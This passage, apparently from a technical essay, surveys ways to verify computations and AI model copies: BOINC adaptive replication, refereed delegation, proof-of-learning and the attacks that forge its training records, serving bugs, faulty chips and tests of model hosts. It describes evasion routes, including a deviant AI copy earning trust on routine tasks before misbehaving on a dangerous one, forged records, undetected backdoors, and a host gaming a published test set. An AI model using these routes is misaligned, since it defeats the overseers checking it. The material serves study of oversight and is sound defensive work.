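Most volunteers' machines consistently return correct results, so checking all of them equally wastes a lot of computing. BOINC offers adaptive replication to reduce this waste. For each machine, the server counts the consecutive results, *N*, that it has confirmed by sending the same job to another machine. Once *N* passes a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that machine's jobs, and the proportion falls towards zero as *N* grows. Anderson reports that this reduces the computing needed from double that of unchecked work to nearly the same amount. SETI@home similarly trusted reliable computers more over time, but kept checking them at random and stopped trusting a computer after a failure.

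A volunteer can exploit this by behaving well at first. Suppose, for illustration, that the server duplicates a job with probability 10/*N* once *N* is above ten. When *N* reaches 1,000, the server checks only 1% of the machine's jobs. If the volunteer then falsifies everything, the server will accept about 99 false results on average before it catches one. However, the machine must complete about 50,000 jobs honestly to reach that point, because *N* counts only the jobs the server duplicated. The false results therefore make up about 0.2% of its output, which fits Anderson's statement that the method can keep errors low even when some volunteers are malicious.

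A low average is enough when every job matters about equally. But a volunteer trying to falsify one particular result at *N* = 1,000 will succeed 99 times out of 100. An AI copy could likewise do thousands of routine tasks properly and misbehave on the one that gives it access to a bank account, so an overseer should not use a copy's good record on harmless actions as a reason to relax checks on dangerous ones.

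MilkyWay@home, another BOINC project, considers a result's importance when deciding whether to check it. In *adaptive validation*, its administrator Travis (2010) announced that the project would always check results that improved its search and would check the others according to each volunteer's error rate. This protects well against false discoveries but less well against a machine that hides a real one, because results that report nothing of interest are not always checked.

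Some scientists do not accept the risk. According to a post in the Einstein@Home forum thread *Quorum of one*, the scientific collaboration behind the project's gravitational-wave search discussed adaptive replication at least twice and voted strongly against it each time. The post adds that results from the pulsar search, which relies heavily on graphics processors (GPUs), were invalid 20 times as often as those from the other searches. BOINC keeps separate records for each program version on each machine, since a computer may be reliable on its main processor but not on its GPU. An overseer of AI copies would have a similar reason to start a new record whenever the weights, serving software or prompt changed.

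### Settling a dispute with a weak referee

When two machines disagree, BOINC sends the task to a third, which may be no more trustworthy. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, showed how a referee with very little computing power can work out for itself which machine is wrong. Their method, refereed delegation, relies on the fact that if two workers run the same program from the same starting point and get different answers, they must have diverged at some first step.

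1. The referee asks both workers for a hash of the program's state halfway through the run.
2. If the hashes match, the workers diverged in the second half. If they differ, the workers diverged in the first half.
3. The referee repeats this on the disputed half until one step remains, where the workers agree on the state before it but not on the state after it.
4. The referee computes that step and rejects any worker that got it wrong.

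Each round halves the disputed part, so a program with a million steps takes about 20 rounds. A cheat may send correct hashes for part of the run, but this only moves the first false step later. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the longer journal version, describes a prototype for Windows programs and reports tests of it on live cloud servers.

The referee reaches the right answer if at least one worker is honest, even if all the others collude. Suppose colluders control a fifth of a large pool and the client picks five workers at random. A majority vote gives the wrong answer if three or more of the five are colluders, which happens 5.8% of the time. Refereed delegation fails only if all five are colluders, which happens 0.03% of the time.

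*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts this method to training and running neural networks. A model's state can be many gigabytes, so hashing it after every step would be slow. During training, workers instead save checkpoints at intervals, and the referee compares the checkpoints' hashes, fewer than 100 at a time, to find the interval where the workers diverged. The workers rerun that interval with more frequent checkpoints, and repeat this until they have narrowed the dispute to one training step. They then compare hashes of each operation within the step, such as a single matrix multiplication, and the referee recomputes only the first one that differs, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If the workers save 20 checkpoints in each run, they repeat less than 6% of the training.

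For this to work, honest workers must produce exactly the same bits. Computers round after every addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different GPUs add numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order on all hardware. It still computes the separate entries of a matrix product in parallel, but adds up the terms of each entry one after another. They measured how much longer this takes than standard software:

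| Model | GPU | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Since at least two workers must do every job, running the larger model this way takes about four times as much computing as running it once without checks. Arun and colleagues put a cryptographic proof of the same computation at 10,000 times the computing of the program itself or more. But their comparison uses 32-bit arithmetic, and operators usually serve models at lower precision to save money, so the overhead in practice could be larger. RepOps also guarantees identical results only when each worker uses a single GPU, and large models need many.

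### Jobs with one correct answer

These methods all need a way to detect wrong results, and most do so by assuming that honest machines return identical results. A language model can meet this condition if the overseer fixes its weights, input, sampling seed and order of arithmetic. Two copies should then produce identical text, and a referee could trace any difference to a single operation. This would expose a copy with altered weights as long as the other copy was sound.

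Much of what AI copies do has no single correct result. Two healthy agents asked to fix the same program may read different files and write different repairs that both work. Voting would flag healthy agents for unusual solutions, and BOINC's numerical tolerances would not help compare two pieces of code. Bisection would find the first step where the agents made different choices, but the referee could not determine which choice was better by recomputing that step.

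BOINC projects can sometimes check a result without comparing it with others. Anderson suggests checking whether the result of a physical simulation conserves energy, which a correct result must do whatever its exact numbers. An overseer could similarly run a set of tests on each agent's repair and accept any version that passes, without a vote. But the tests cover only the faults that somebody thought to look for, and a deviant copy could write a repair that passes them all and still leaves a security hole.

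## Proof-of-learning: checking how a model's weights were made

An overseer who distrusts an operator may want to know how the model's weights were made. Refereed delegation can settle this only if a second party trains the same model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a scheme in *Proof-of-Learning* with a single trainer, who records the training run, and a verifier, who repeats parts of it. They intended it for settling who owns a model after a theft and for checking training that an owner has outsourced to other people's machines.

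### What the trainer records

Training changes the weights in many small steps. In each step, the computer takes a batch of examples, works out how every weight should change to reduce the model's errors on them, and moves the weights in that direction. A setting called the learning rate determines how far they move. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. Jia and colleagues trained two small image classifiers for 200 epochs of 390 steps each, or 78,000 steps.

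1. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals. Each saved state is a checkpoint, and the steps between two checkpoints form a segment.
2. The trainer also logs which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
3. The trainer signs and timestamps the record, so that nobody can copy it and claim to have had it first.
4. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look like a random draw from a standard distribution. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs a record of its own.
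5. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the steps of that segment, and accepts the segment if the result lies within a distance δ of the next checkpoint.

Without the fourth step, a thief could present the stolen model as a lucky starting point, train it a little further, and submit an accurate record of that further training. The statistical test is sensitive enough to prevent this. It rejected one classifier's weights after seven training steps on average, and the other's after a single step.

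The verifier needs the tolerance δ because graphics processors do not repeat a training run exactly. For the smaller classifier, repeating one step gave an error of about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating the whole run with the same starting weights and batches gave an error of 96% of that distance. Segments therefore have to be short, and δ must be larger than any error an honest trainer's run would produce but much smaller than the distance between independently trained models. Because of these errors, the verifier also cannot compare hashes unless the trainer fixes the order of arithmetic operations, as *Verde* does, which slows training.

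A tight threshold causes false alarms, which become more likely the more segments the verifier checks. This gives verifiers a reason to loosen the threshold, which makes forgery easier.

### Forging a record inside the tolerance

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows how someone who has stolen a model's final weights, but not its training record, can forge the record. The forger makes up a series of checkpoints from a random start to the stolen weights, each less than δ from the next, and then alters the training images slightly until training on them hardly changes the model. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights barely move, so they end up close enough to the next checkpoint to pass.

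This attack contradicts two assumptions: that the tolerance is too small to hide a forgery, and that a forger gains nothing by altering the data. On CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, the forged records needed about 1,000 steps to pass. The faster version of the attack produced them in less time than the honest record took, provided they had fewer than about 6,000 steps. A more direct method, which alters one batch so that a single step jumps to the stolen weights, gave errors about eight times those of honest training.

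Three of the scheme's original authors and a new colleague replied in a blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* (Fang, Jia and colleagues). They noticed that even for honest records, the reproduction errors in Zhang's experiments were a tenth of those in the original paper, and inferred that Zhang and colleagues had created and checked the records on the same machine. They also argued that the verifier should choose how often to save checkpoints, and reported that the attack failed on a harder dataset, CIFAR-100, with a checkpoint every 10 steps instead of every 100. They recommended publishing only hashes of the training data, because a forger without the data would struggle to construct the altered images. Publishing only hashes may stop a thief, but it wouldn't stop an operator who forges the record of its own model, since the operator has the data.

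The post described the problems as "easily addressed", but the same group soon found an attack that takes much less computation. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), the forger again places made-up checkpoints between a random start and the stolen weights, but logs a minute learning rate. When the verifier repeats the training steps, the weights barely move whatever the data, so the forger can list random data and commit to it in advance. With a checkpoint every 10 steps, an honest trainer does the equivalent of about 30 forward passes (runs of the model on an input) for each segment, while the forger does less than one. The method was more than 40 times faster than Zhang's, and the forged records passed even when the verifier checked every segment.

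Small errors add up over a long training record. Fang and colleagues used an error threshold of 0.8% of the distance between unrelated models. With an error of that size in each segment, a forger can cover the whole distance in about 125 segments, and a training record may have thousands.

They proposed scaling the tolerance to the size of each update, meaning the change in the weights over a segment. The verifier accepts a segment only if the error is smaller than both the recorded update and the recomputed one. If the learning rate is tiny, the recomputed update is almost zero, and so is the tolerance. With this rule, the verifier rejected both kinds of forgery and, in five runs, accepted honest training with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual. There is no proof that the rule would stop every forgery.

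A forger might also look for a genuine training path that reaches the stolen weights with less computation. Fang and colleagues tried reordering the data, generating synthetic data and manipulating the training algorithm, and none of these methods worked. When they tried each training image in turn, none moved a separately initialised model closer to the stolen weights. But they could not prove that no such path exists, and concluded that a proof would require a better theory of how neural networks learn.

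### Which segments to recompute

Recomputing every segment would take as much computation as training the model, so Jia and colleagues suggested checking only the few largest updates in each epoch. They wanted to catch a forger who joins the record of a short training run from a random start to the record of a little extra training of the stolen model. Every step in the combined record is valid except the jump between the two parts. A verifier who checked 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have one chance in 390 of finding that jump. But the jump was far larger than any genuine update, so checking the largest update in each epoch found it immediately.

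A forger can exploit this rule by controlling the size of the updates. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that a forger who knew how many updates the verifier would check could make that many genuine ones with a very large learning rate. Fang and colleagues carried out this attack against a verifier who checked five updates per epoch. The verifier selected the five genuine updates every time and never checked the fabricated ones.

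In this example, a record has 10,000 segments, divided into 200 epochs of 50, and a verifier can recompute only 1,000 segments. The table shows the chance of finding at least one forged segment under three ways of choosing which to recompute, assuming that recomputing a forged segment always exposes it.

| What the forger does | Five largest in each epoch | 1,000 at random | Largest in each epoch, plus 800 at random |
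|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one very large jump | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Hides that jump behind five larger genuine updates in every epoch | 0% | 10% | 8% |
| Forges 10 small segments | 0% | 65% | 57% |
| Forges 100 small segments | 0% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Forges 9,000 segments and makes the five largest in each epoch genuine | 0% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Random checks work well against a forger who wants to avoid the cost of training, because saving much money requires forging much of the record. If 9,000 of a run's 10,000 segments are forged, two random checks have a 99% chance of finding a forged one. If 100 are forged, the verifier needs about 295 checks for a 95% chance. But a trainer who wants to hide a short period of training on harmful data may need to forge only a few segments. If 10 are forged, the verifier has to recompute about 2,590 segments for a 95% chance, which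 is about a quarter of the run.

The random draw of what to check must also come after the trainer has committed to the record, as in an election audit. *SEDULity* (2025), a design for blockchains, follows this order. For each stage of training, the trainer uploads the starting weights, the seed and a hash of the result. Once the record is complete, each member of a committee picks stages at random, repeats them and compares hashes. This requires honest machines to produce identical bits.

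The seed should come from outside the record. If the verifier derived it from a hash of the record, the forger could keep changing an unimportant detail until the sample missed every forged segment. With 10 forged segments and 1,000 checks, that would take about three attempts.

Selecting segments at random does not help if forged segments pass the test. If the forger used the tiny learning rate and the verifier used a fixed threshold, every entry in the table would be zero.

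### Records that misstate the data

A training record can lead to the right weights but list the wrong data. Two different batches may change the weights in nearly the same way, so a trainer could use one and log the other, which is known as data forging. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies this to disputes over whether a developer trained on a particular person's data, in which the developer produces a log that omits that person's data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) considers a developer who has promised to remove certain data from a model but replaces a batch containing them with a similar one that keeps their effect.

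Data forging would also undermine schemes that restrict what developers may train on. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would license internet data to AI companies. The trust would need to verify that the companies had trained on no other data.

The attack may be less practical than it first appeared. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing methods match the original updates so poorly that a verifier can easily detect the forgery. In theory, infinitely many batches may produce the same update if their contents can be any real numbers, but actual images and labels can take only certain values, which makes a match harder to find. A verifier can detect the forgery only if its tolerance is smaller than the remaining difference between the updates.

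In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud define a proof of training data as any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In one method, the trainer commits to its random seed in advance, which limits its freedom to choose convenient randomness afterwards. Another method relies on a model temporarily doing better on examples it has just seen. If the model does not show this effect on a logged batch at the next checkpoint, the trainer may not have used that batch. Together, their checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

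### Later repairs

Some verifiers may have no access to the training data, for example because of privacy law. One earlier scheme worked without the data by checking six statistical properties of the checkpoints. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) defeated it in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* with a forged record that matched the honest one on five properties and looked better on the sixth.

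They also describe an attack that recomputation would miss. The forger submits a training program that secretly pulls the weights towards the stolen model. The program did produce the logged result, so the verifier gets the same result by running it.

Their repair tests how much information the checkpoints contain about the data. The verifier searches for a small set of synthetic images that reproduces the logged path when fed to the submitted training program. It then trains new models on these images and measures the models' accuracy on real images. If the weights came from honest training, the synthetic images should resemble real data and produce more accurate models. When several people claim the same model, the verifier accepts the record with the highest accuracy.

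With the largest synthetic sets, the honest record had higher accuracy than all seven forgeries for each of six combinations of model and dataset. In the closest case its accuracy was only 1.07 times that of the best forgery, and with smaller sets a forgery sometimes scored higher. The method also ranks rival records, which suits an ownership dispute, but an overseer checking a single company usually has only one record. Chang and colleagues tested image classifiers and left large language models as an open problem.

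Model size is an obstacle for any scheme that stores checkpoints. The smaller of the classifiers in the original experiments had about 270,000 weights. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, 10,000 checkpoints would take up 1.4 petabytes.

Cryptographic proofs could avoid the tolerance problem because the trainer proves that it carried out the computation exactly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it runs for a long time, often uses randomness and involves far more computation. The survey also describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its dataset and weights, proves that the weights came from training on that dataset, and later answers auditors' questions about them.

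*Training Witnesses* (2026) assumes a malicious trainer who controls the training program, data, memory and storage. Its method requires trust in hashing steps, which take little compute, instead of trust in the compute-intensive training procedure. Someone must still check that the hashing steps run correctly, but this is a smaller task than checking the training.

### From the record to the running copies

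Even a perfect training record describes the history of only one file. To check that 10,000 running copies match that file, the overseer can use remote attestation, which compares a hash of the weights in each server's memory with the approved file's hash. Exact hashes work here because copying a file, unlike repeating its training, reproduces the weights exactly. Hashing also takes little enough compute that the overseer can check every copy instead of a sample.

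*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes proving that a training process took place from reporting a hash of the final model. The overseer needs both, because a matching hash shows that a copy has the approved weights but not how they were made, and a training record does not show which weights a server has loaded.

Operators often convert weights to lower precision or rearrange them for different chips, and each version has its own hash. The overseer would have to repeat each conversion and approve the result, or healthy copies would fail the check. A dishonest server could also keep the approved file to answer hash requests while serving customers with different weights. Detecting this requires trusted hardware that measures the weights in use, or a check of the model's outputs.

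A hash check of memory misses an altered system prompt or a fault in software outside that memory. The training record does not reveal these problems either, because it ends before the operator deploys the model.

Neither check rules out conditional misbehaviour. If a developer trains a model on data that plant a backdoor and records the training accurately, the record is valid and every copy has the correct hash. The record could still help an investigator, who would know exactly which data to search, but a few harmful examples may be hard to recognise among billions of ordinary ones.

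## Faulty servers and processors: deviant copies that are not trying to hide

Copies with the right weights can still give worse answers if the systems running them are faulty. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems had this effect on some copies of its Claude models, while other copies of the same models worked normally. No copy was trying to avoid detection, yet Anthropic took about a month to fix the earliest bug. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the causes and the reasons for the delay.

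### Three overlapping bugs

On August 5, Anthropic's routing software began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. The company had configured these servers for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and they gave worse answers to short requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

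On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others received code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The remaining bug affected how servers picked each token. Servers draw at random from only the most likely tokens, usually those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. To find these quickly on TPUs, Anthropic used an approximate method that could make mistakes among the least likely tokens. A bug in the TPU compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method drop the most likely token. A workaround Anthropic had added in December 2024 happened to hide this bug. In late August 2025, Anthropic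 removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs as resolved on September 9. Three days later it added that one of them had also affected Claude Opus 3, which the company had learned from user reports. Anthropic also reversed the token-picking change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the bug on that model.

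### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Before a full release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, its engineers make spot checks, and a small "canary" group of users gets the new version first. None of these checks revealed the problem. One reason, quoted by Willison (2025), is that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". An agent that writes a broken line of code may repair it, so its final score hardly changes. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

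A test can also miss a fault if its requests are handled differently from real traffic. A question sent straight to a correctly configured server cannot reveal a routing error. The compiler bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), so a copy could answer well on a quiet test server and badly under load. The bug also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

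Users reported problems, but their reports were confusing because each bug had different symptoms and many people saw no problem. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

Anthropic has since switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method for finding the most likely tokens, and added a test for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the production system.

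The software developer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, was struck by the "apparent absence of unit tests", which check one component of a program at a time. For the compiler bug, such a test could have fed random lists of probabilities, in batches of many sizes, to both the approximate method and an exact one. Dropping the most likely token even once would have proved the approximate method faulty, without anyone having to judge whether Claude's answers had become slightly worse.

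### Reaching a bad server and recognising it

The misrouted share varied a great deal between the services through which customers use Claude, and so did the number of independent requests needed to reach a bad server:

| Service and time | Share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted | Requests for a 95% chance of at least one misrouted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from August 5 | 0.8% | 373 |
| Anthropic, worst hour on August 31 | 16% | 18 |
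| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | about 1,660 |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | over 748,000 |

But a tester who reaches a bad server may not realise it. Suppose healthy servers fail 10% of a set of hard questions and misrouted requests fail 15%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only from 10% to 10.04%. A tester who already knew the normal rate exactly would need about six million answers to detect this rise with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate. In the worst hour, about 16,000 would be enough.

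If each answer were labeled with the type of server that produced it, the tester could count failures separately for each type. About 58,000 questions would then be enough in the early weeks, because about 470 of them would go to the wrong servers. A tester who also knew which type of server should handle short requests could skip the quality test and would need only the 373 requests, since the label would show the error. More sensitive statistical comparisons of the outputs, or replaying recorded answers on a trusted machine, could also reduce the number of requests needed.

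These figures assume that each request is routed independently. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation would probably go there too. If they always did, 100 questions in one session would have a 0.8% chance of reaching a bad server, compared with 55% for 100 questions in separate sessions. If each follow-up had a 5% chance of being routed afresh, the single session's chance would rise to about 5%. A tester searching for a bad server should therefore start a new session for every question. Once a session looks suspicious, the tester can ask more questions in it, since they will probably reach the same server.

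### Faults that a fresh session cannot reveal

In 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse, and Anthropic's evaluations again did not reproduce the problem at first. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products, none of which affected customers who called the models directly through the API. One change, made on March 4 and reversed on April 7, lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it respond faster.

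Another change was meant to save computation. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. Repeating a challenge in fresh sessions would never have exposed it. The overseer would have had to leave a session idle for more than an hour and then ask about something Claude had worked out earlier.

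The third change was an instruction in the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. It later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the instruction had reduced performance by 3% on two models. Every copy with the new prompt had the same fault, so the version without the line served as the reference.

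### Processors that compute wrong results

Faulty hardware can also make a copy deviant. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes "mercurial" cores at Google, processor cores that sometimes compute wrong results even though they passed the manufacturer's tests. Often nothing crashes and no warning appears, so engineers call the problem silent data corruption. The full paper, as quoted in SRE Weekly's *Issue #273*, reports "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines", or very roughly one machine in a thousand.

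That rate is for ordinary processors, but AI models may be more exposed because each copy needs many chips. Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips. If one AI chip in 1,000 were faulty and each copy ran on 32 chips, roughly 315 out of 10,000 copies would have at least one faulty chip. Many of these copies might rarely give a noticeably wrong answer, since most faults affect only some calculations.

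Meta's engineers look for such faults by giving machines calculations with known answers. According to *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), they can test machines with random data during maintenance or while preparing them for a new job. This doesn't interrupt useful work, but busy machines are rarely tested. The engineers can also take every machine out of service for testing on a fixed schedule, such as every 15 days, which covers the whole fleet but interrupts more work.

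The tests use varied data because a faulty processor may handle most numbers correctly. *Silent data corruptions at scale* (Reid, 2021) lists timing errors, manufacturing variation and wear among the causes that Meta's engineers identified. A circuit has to finish each step before the next tick of the processor's clock, and some inputs take longer than others. For example, an addition takes longer when it carries a digit across many places. A slightly slow circuit may fail only on the slower inputs. Heat, low voltage and age can slow it further, so the same calculation may be right when the processor is cool and wrong under heavy load. Govindaraju found that a small change in a program could greatly change how reliably it ran, because different instructions use different parts of the core.

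If one random input in a million triggers a fault, a test needs about three million inputs to have a 95% chance of finding it. A processor can perform that many simple operations in well under a second, but three million answers from a language model would be expensive. More inputs do not help if the test isn't run under the conditions that trigger the fault. If the fault appears only when the chip is hot, and the chip is hot in one test out of five, it takes 14 tests to have a 95% chance of finding it. At 15-day intervals, that is seven months. Wear adds another delay, because a chip can become faulty the day after passing a test. Even if every test were perfect, a chip that became faulty between tests would produce wrong results for about a week on average before the next one.

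Where the reference runs also matters. SRE Weekly quotes a case from Google in which a core made the same error whenever it encrypted data with AES, a standard encryption method. Other machines got gibberish when they decrypted the data, but decrypting it on the same core cancelled out the error and returned the original text, so a test that did both steps on that core would have passed every time.

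Later work continues to look for better tests. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) is about defective chips that factory tests miss. *ITHICA* (2026) checks instructions within the same program thread that runs them. Any check on the same core has to avoid the problem in Google's AES case, where the core's own errors made the result look right.

### When the tested machine does not adapt

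Unlike in an election audit, random inputs are useful in these tests only for covering more of the calculations that might fail. A faulty chip cannot prepare for a test, so the operator can publish the questions, reuse them and keep to a predictable schedule. The operator can also concentrate on older machines, or on a processor model that has failed before, without the risk that faults will move to the machines it tests less.

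Sharing challenges works well here too, as long as the machines' faults are unrelated. Every machine can run the same millions of calculations. To find a design flaw common to every processor of one type, the operator would need answers from a different type of processor.

Still, a test may fail to recreate the conditions that cause a fault, as OpenAI found when a data service used by ChatGPT kept crashing. Bronson's *Core dump epidemiology* describes how the company's engineers first studied a few crashes closely. They ruled out faulty hardware because crashes had occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They then used a script to classify every crash record from the past year, and found that the crashes fell into two groups with different causes.

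One group of crashes occurred in a single region, began on a clear date and never involved long-running virtual machines. The engineers traced all of these crashes to one physical computer. Several weeks of stress tests failed to reproduce its fault, but the crashes stopped once the engineers removed that computer from service. The other group came from an 18-year-old bug in a widely used software library. The bug was present across the fleet and caused more than a dozen crashes a day.

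The faulty computer had been hard to spot partly because it kept appearing under new names. Cloud operators divide physical computers into virtual machines, and whenever OpenAI discarded one virtual machine and started another, the new one could run on the same faulty hardware without being linked to the earlier failures. OpenAI now usually reuses its virtual machines so that repeated failures are recorded under the same name. An overseer of AI copies could also link repeated failures by recording which physical chips produced each answer, because a copy may run for only a few minutes, while a faulty chip can stay in service for years.

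## Hosts of open-weight models: asking every provider the same questions

Companies that host other developers' models can have bugs like Anthropic's, and they can also save money by serving something cheaper to run than what they advertise. Most users rent access to large open-weight models from these hosts because few people can run one themselves. Wu and colleagues note that the smallest recommended deployment of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes 16 GPUs. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). On October 5, 2026, the price comparison *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 hosts for Kimi K3, some of which stored the weights at only four bits per number.

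Moonshot tests hosts of open-weight models by sending them all the same requests and comparing their answers with those of its own service. This is the closest working example of a shared challenge, although it compares companies rather than individual copies of a model.

### The tool-call test

Kimi K2 often works as an agent, so it has to call tools, which means writing a structured request for another program to carry out, such as a web search. In 2025, users complained that these calls went wrong on some hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* describes the test that the company built in response. It sends 4,000 requests to each host and checks whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service does. If the host calls a tool on *H* requests, Moonshot on *M*, and both on *B*, the host's score is

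F1 = 2*B*/(*H* + *M*).

The test also measures what share of the host's tool calls have the format that the request specified. These are some of the results for one version of Kimi K2 on November 15, 2025:

| Service | Tool calls in 4,000 requests | F1 | Calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | 84% on average when repeated | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 80% or more | 100% |
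| Together | 1,266 | 80% or more | 72% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 70% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 51% | 84% |

Even two runs of Moonshot's own service differ, because the model samples its words at random. An F1 of 84% means two healthy runs make different decisions on about 400 of the 4,000 requests. Moonshot accepts any host that scores above 80%. Twelve of the 14 outside deployments passed, but Nebius's score implies its model missed about 790 of the 1,274 calls that Moonshot's made.

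F1 can also make a large fault look small. In the same test of another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's service called a tool on 1,958 requests and averaged 76% when the test was repeated. The host Chutes called a tool on 3,657 requests, nearly all of them, and still scored 68%. A host that called a tool on every request would score 66%. This fault is much clearer from the number of calls than from the score.

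### Honest hosts that failed

Many hosts run models with vLLM, a free serving program. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of running Moonshot's test on the program. At first, only 218 tool calls succeeded, compared with nearly 1,300 on Moonshot's service.

The weights were correct, but the software prepared the prompts badly. It left out the marker that tells the model to begin its answer, so the model often continued the user's text. It also converted empty messages into lists, which put a line of stray code in the prompt, and it discarded valid calls whose identifiers were in a slightly unusual format. Once the engineer and Moonshot had fixed the prompts, 1,007 calls succeeded and F1 reached 83.6%, about the same as in a repeat run of Moonshot's own service.

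Another 318 calls still failed the format check. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the current request did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which allows the model to name only the available tools, and vLLM had no equivalent. At six of the 14 outside deployments, 72% to 76% of calls had a valid format, which suggests that all six lacked such a component. If Moonshot had compared hosts only with each other, it would have found two large groups that disagreed, with no majority large enough to settle which was right.

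Moonshot's own service was the reference for judging other hosts, but it combined the published weights with software that those hosts did not have. That software hid a mistake in the test. Some early test requests contained badly formed tool identifiers, which the model tended to imitate. Moonshot's service corrects such identifiers before the model reads them, so the mistake lowered only other hosts' scores. Moonshot has since corrected the requests. It also competes with the companies it tests, which is a reason to want a second reference from somebody else.

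### The 2026 version

Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, together with its Kimi K2.6 model in 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many reports of poor performance came from hosts using the wrong sampling settings. After Moonshot began enforcing the right ones on its own service, it still found a large gap between that service and others on a public benchmark. The new test has six parts, each meant to expose a particular kind of fault:

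| Part | What it tests | Moonshot's score |
|---|---|---|
| Settings check | Whether the host enforces the required sampling settings | Hosts must pass before continuing |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, as a five-minute first test | 91.0% |
| MMMU Pro | Whether the host prepares images correctly | 78.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Very long answers to mathematics problems, which can reveal memory bugs and low-precision weights | 98.4% |
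| Tool calls | The two measures from 2025 | Recorded answers serve as the reference |
| SWE-Bench | Complete programming tasks | Not published |

The whole sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. That is practical for a few dozen hosts, but running it on every copy in a large deployment would occupy each copy for most of a day. Moonshot also lets hosts test models before release, helps fix the serving software, and plans a public leaderboard to give hosts a commercial reason to do well.

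The live reference may not last as long as the models. Moonshot plans to retire Kimi K2.6 from its own service at the end of December 2026, according to TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models*. The recorded answers will remain useful, but nobody will be able to collect new ones from that service. Anyone with enough hardware could run the published weights as a replacement, although vLLM's experience shows that a run with the right weights can easily go wrong.

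Moonshot has published half of the 4,000 tool-call requests along with its own answers. The testing program in EvalScope's *k2 verifier* includes them, so customers can check a host themselves. But a dishonest host could keep a list of the 2,000 public requests, answer those with a good deployment, and answer all other requests with one like Nebius's. A customer would then measure an F1 of about 84% on the public half, while the hidden half would give about 51%. Moonshot could notice this by comparing the halves, but only the first time, because a host can record the hidden requests when they arrive.

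### Comparing distributions of answers

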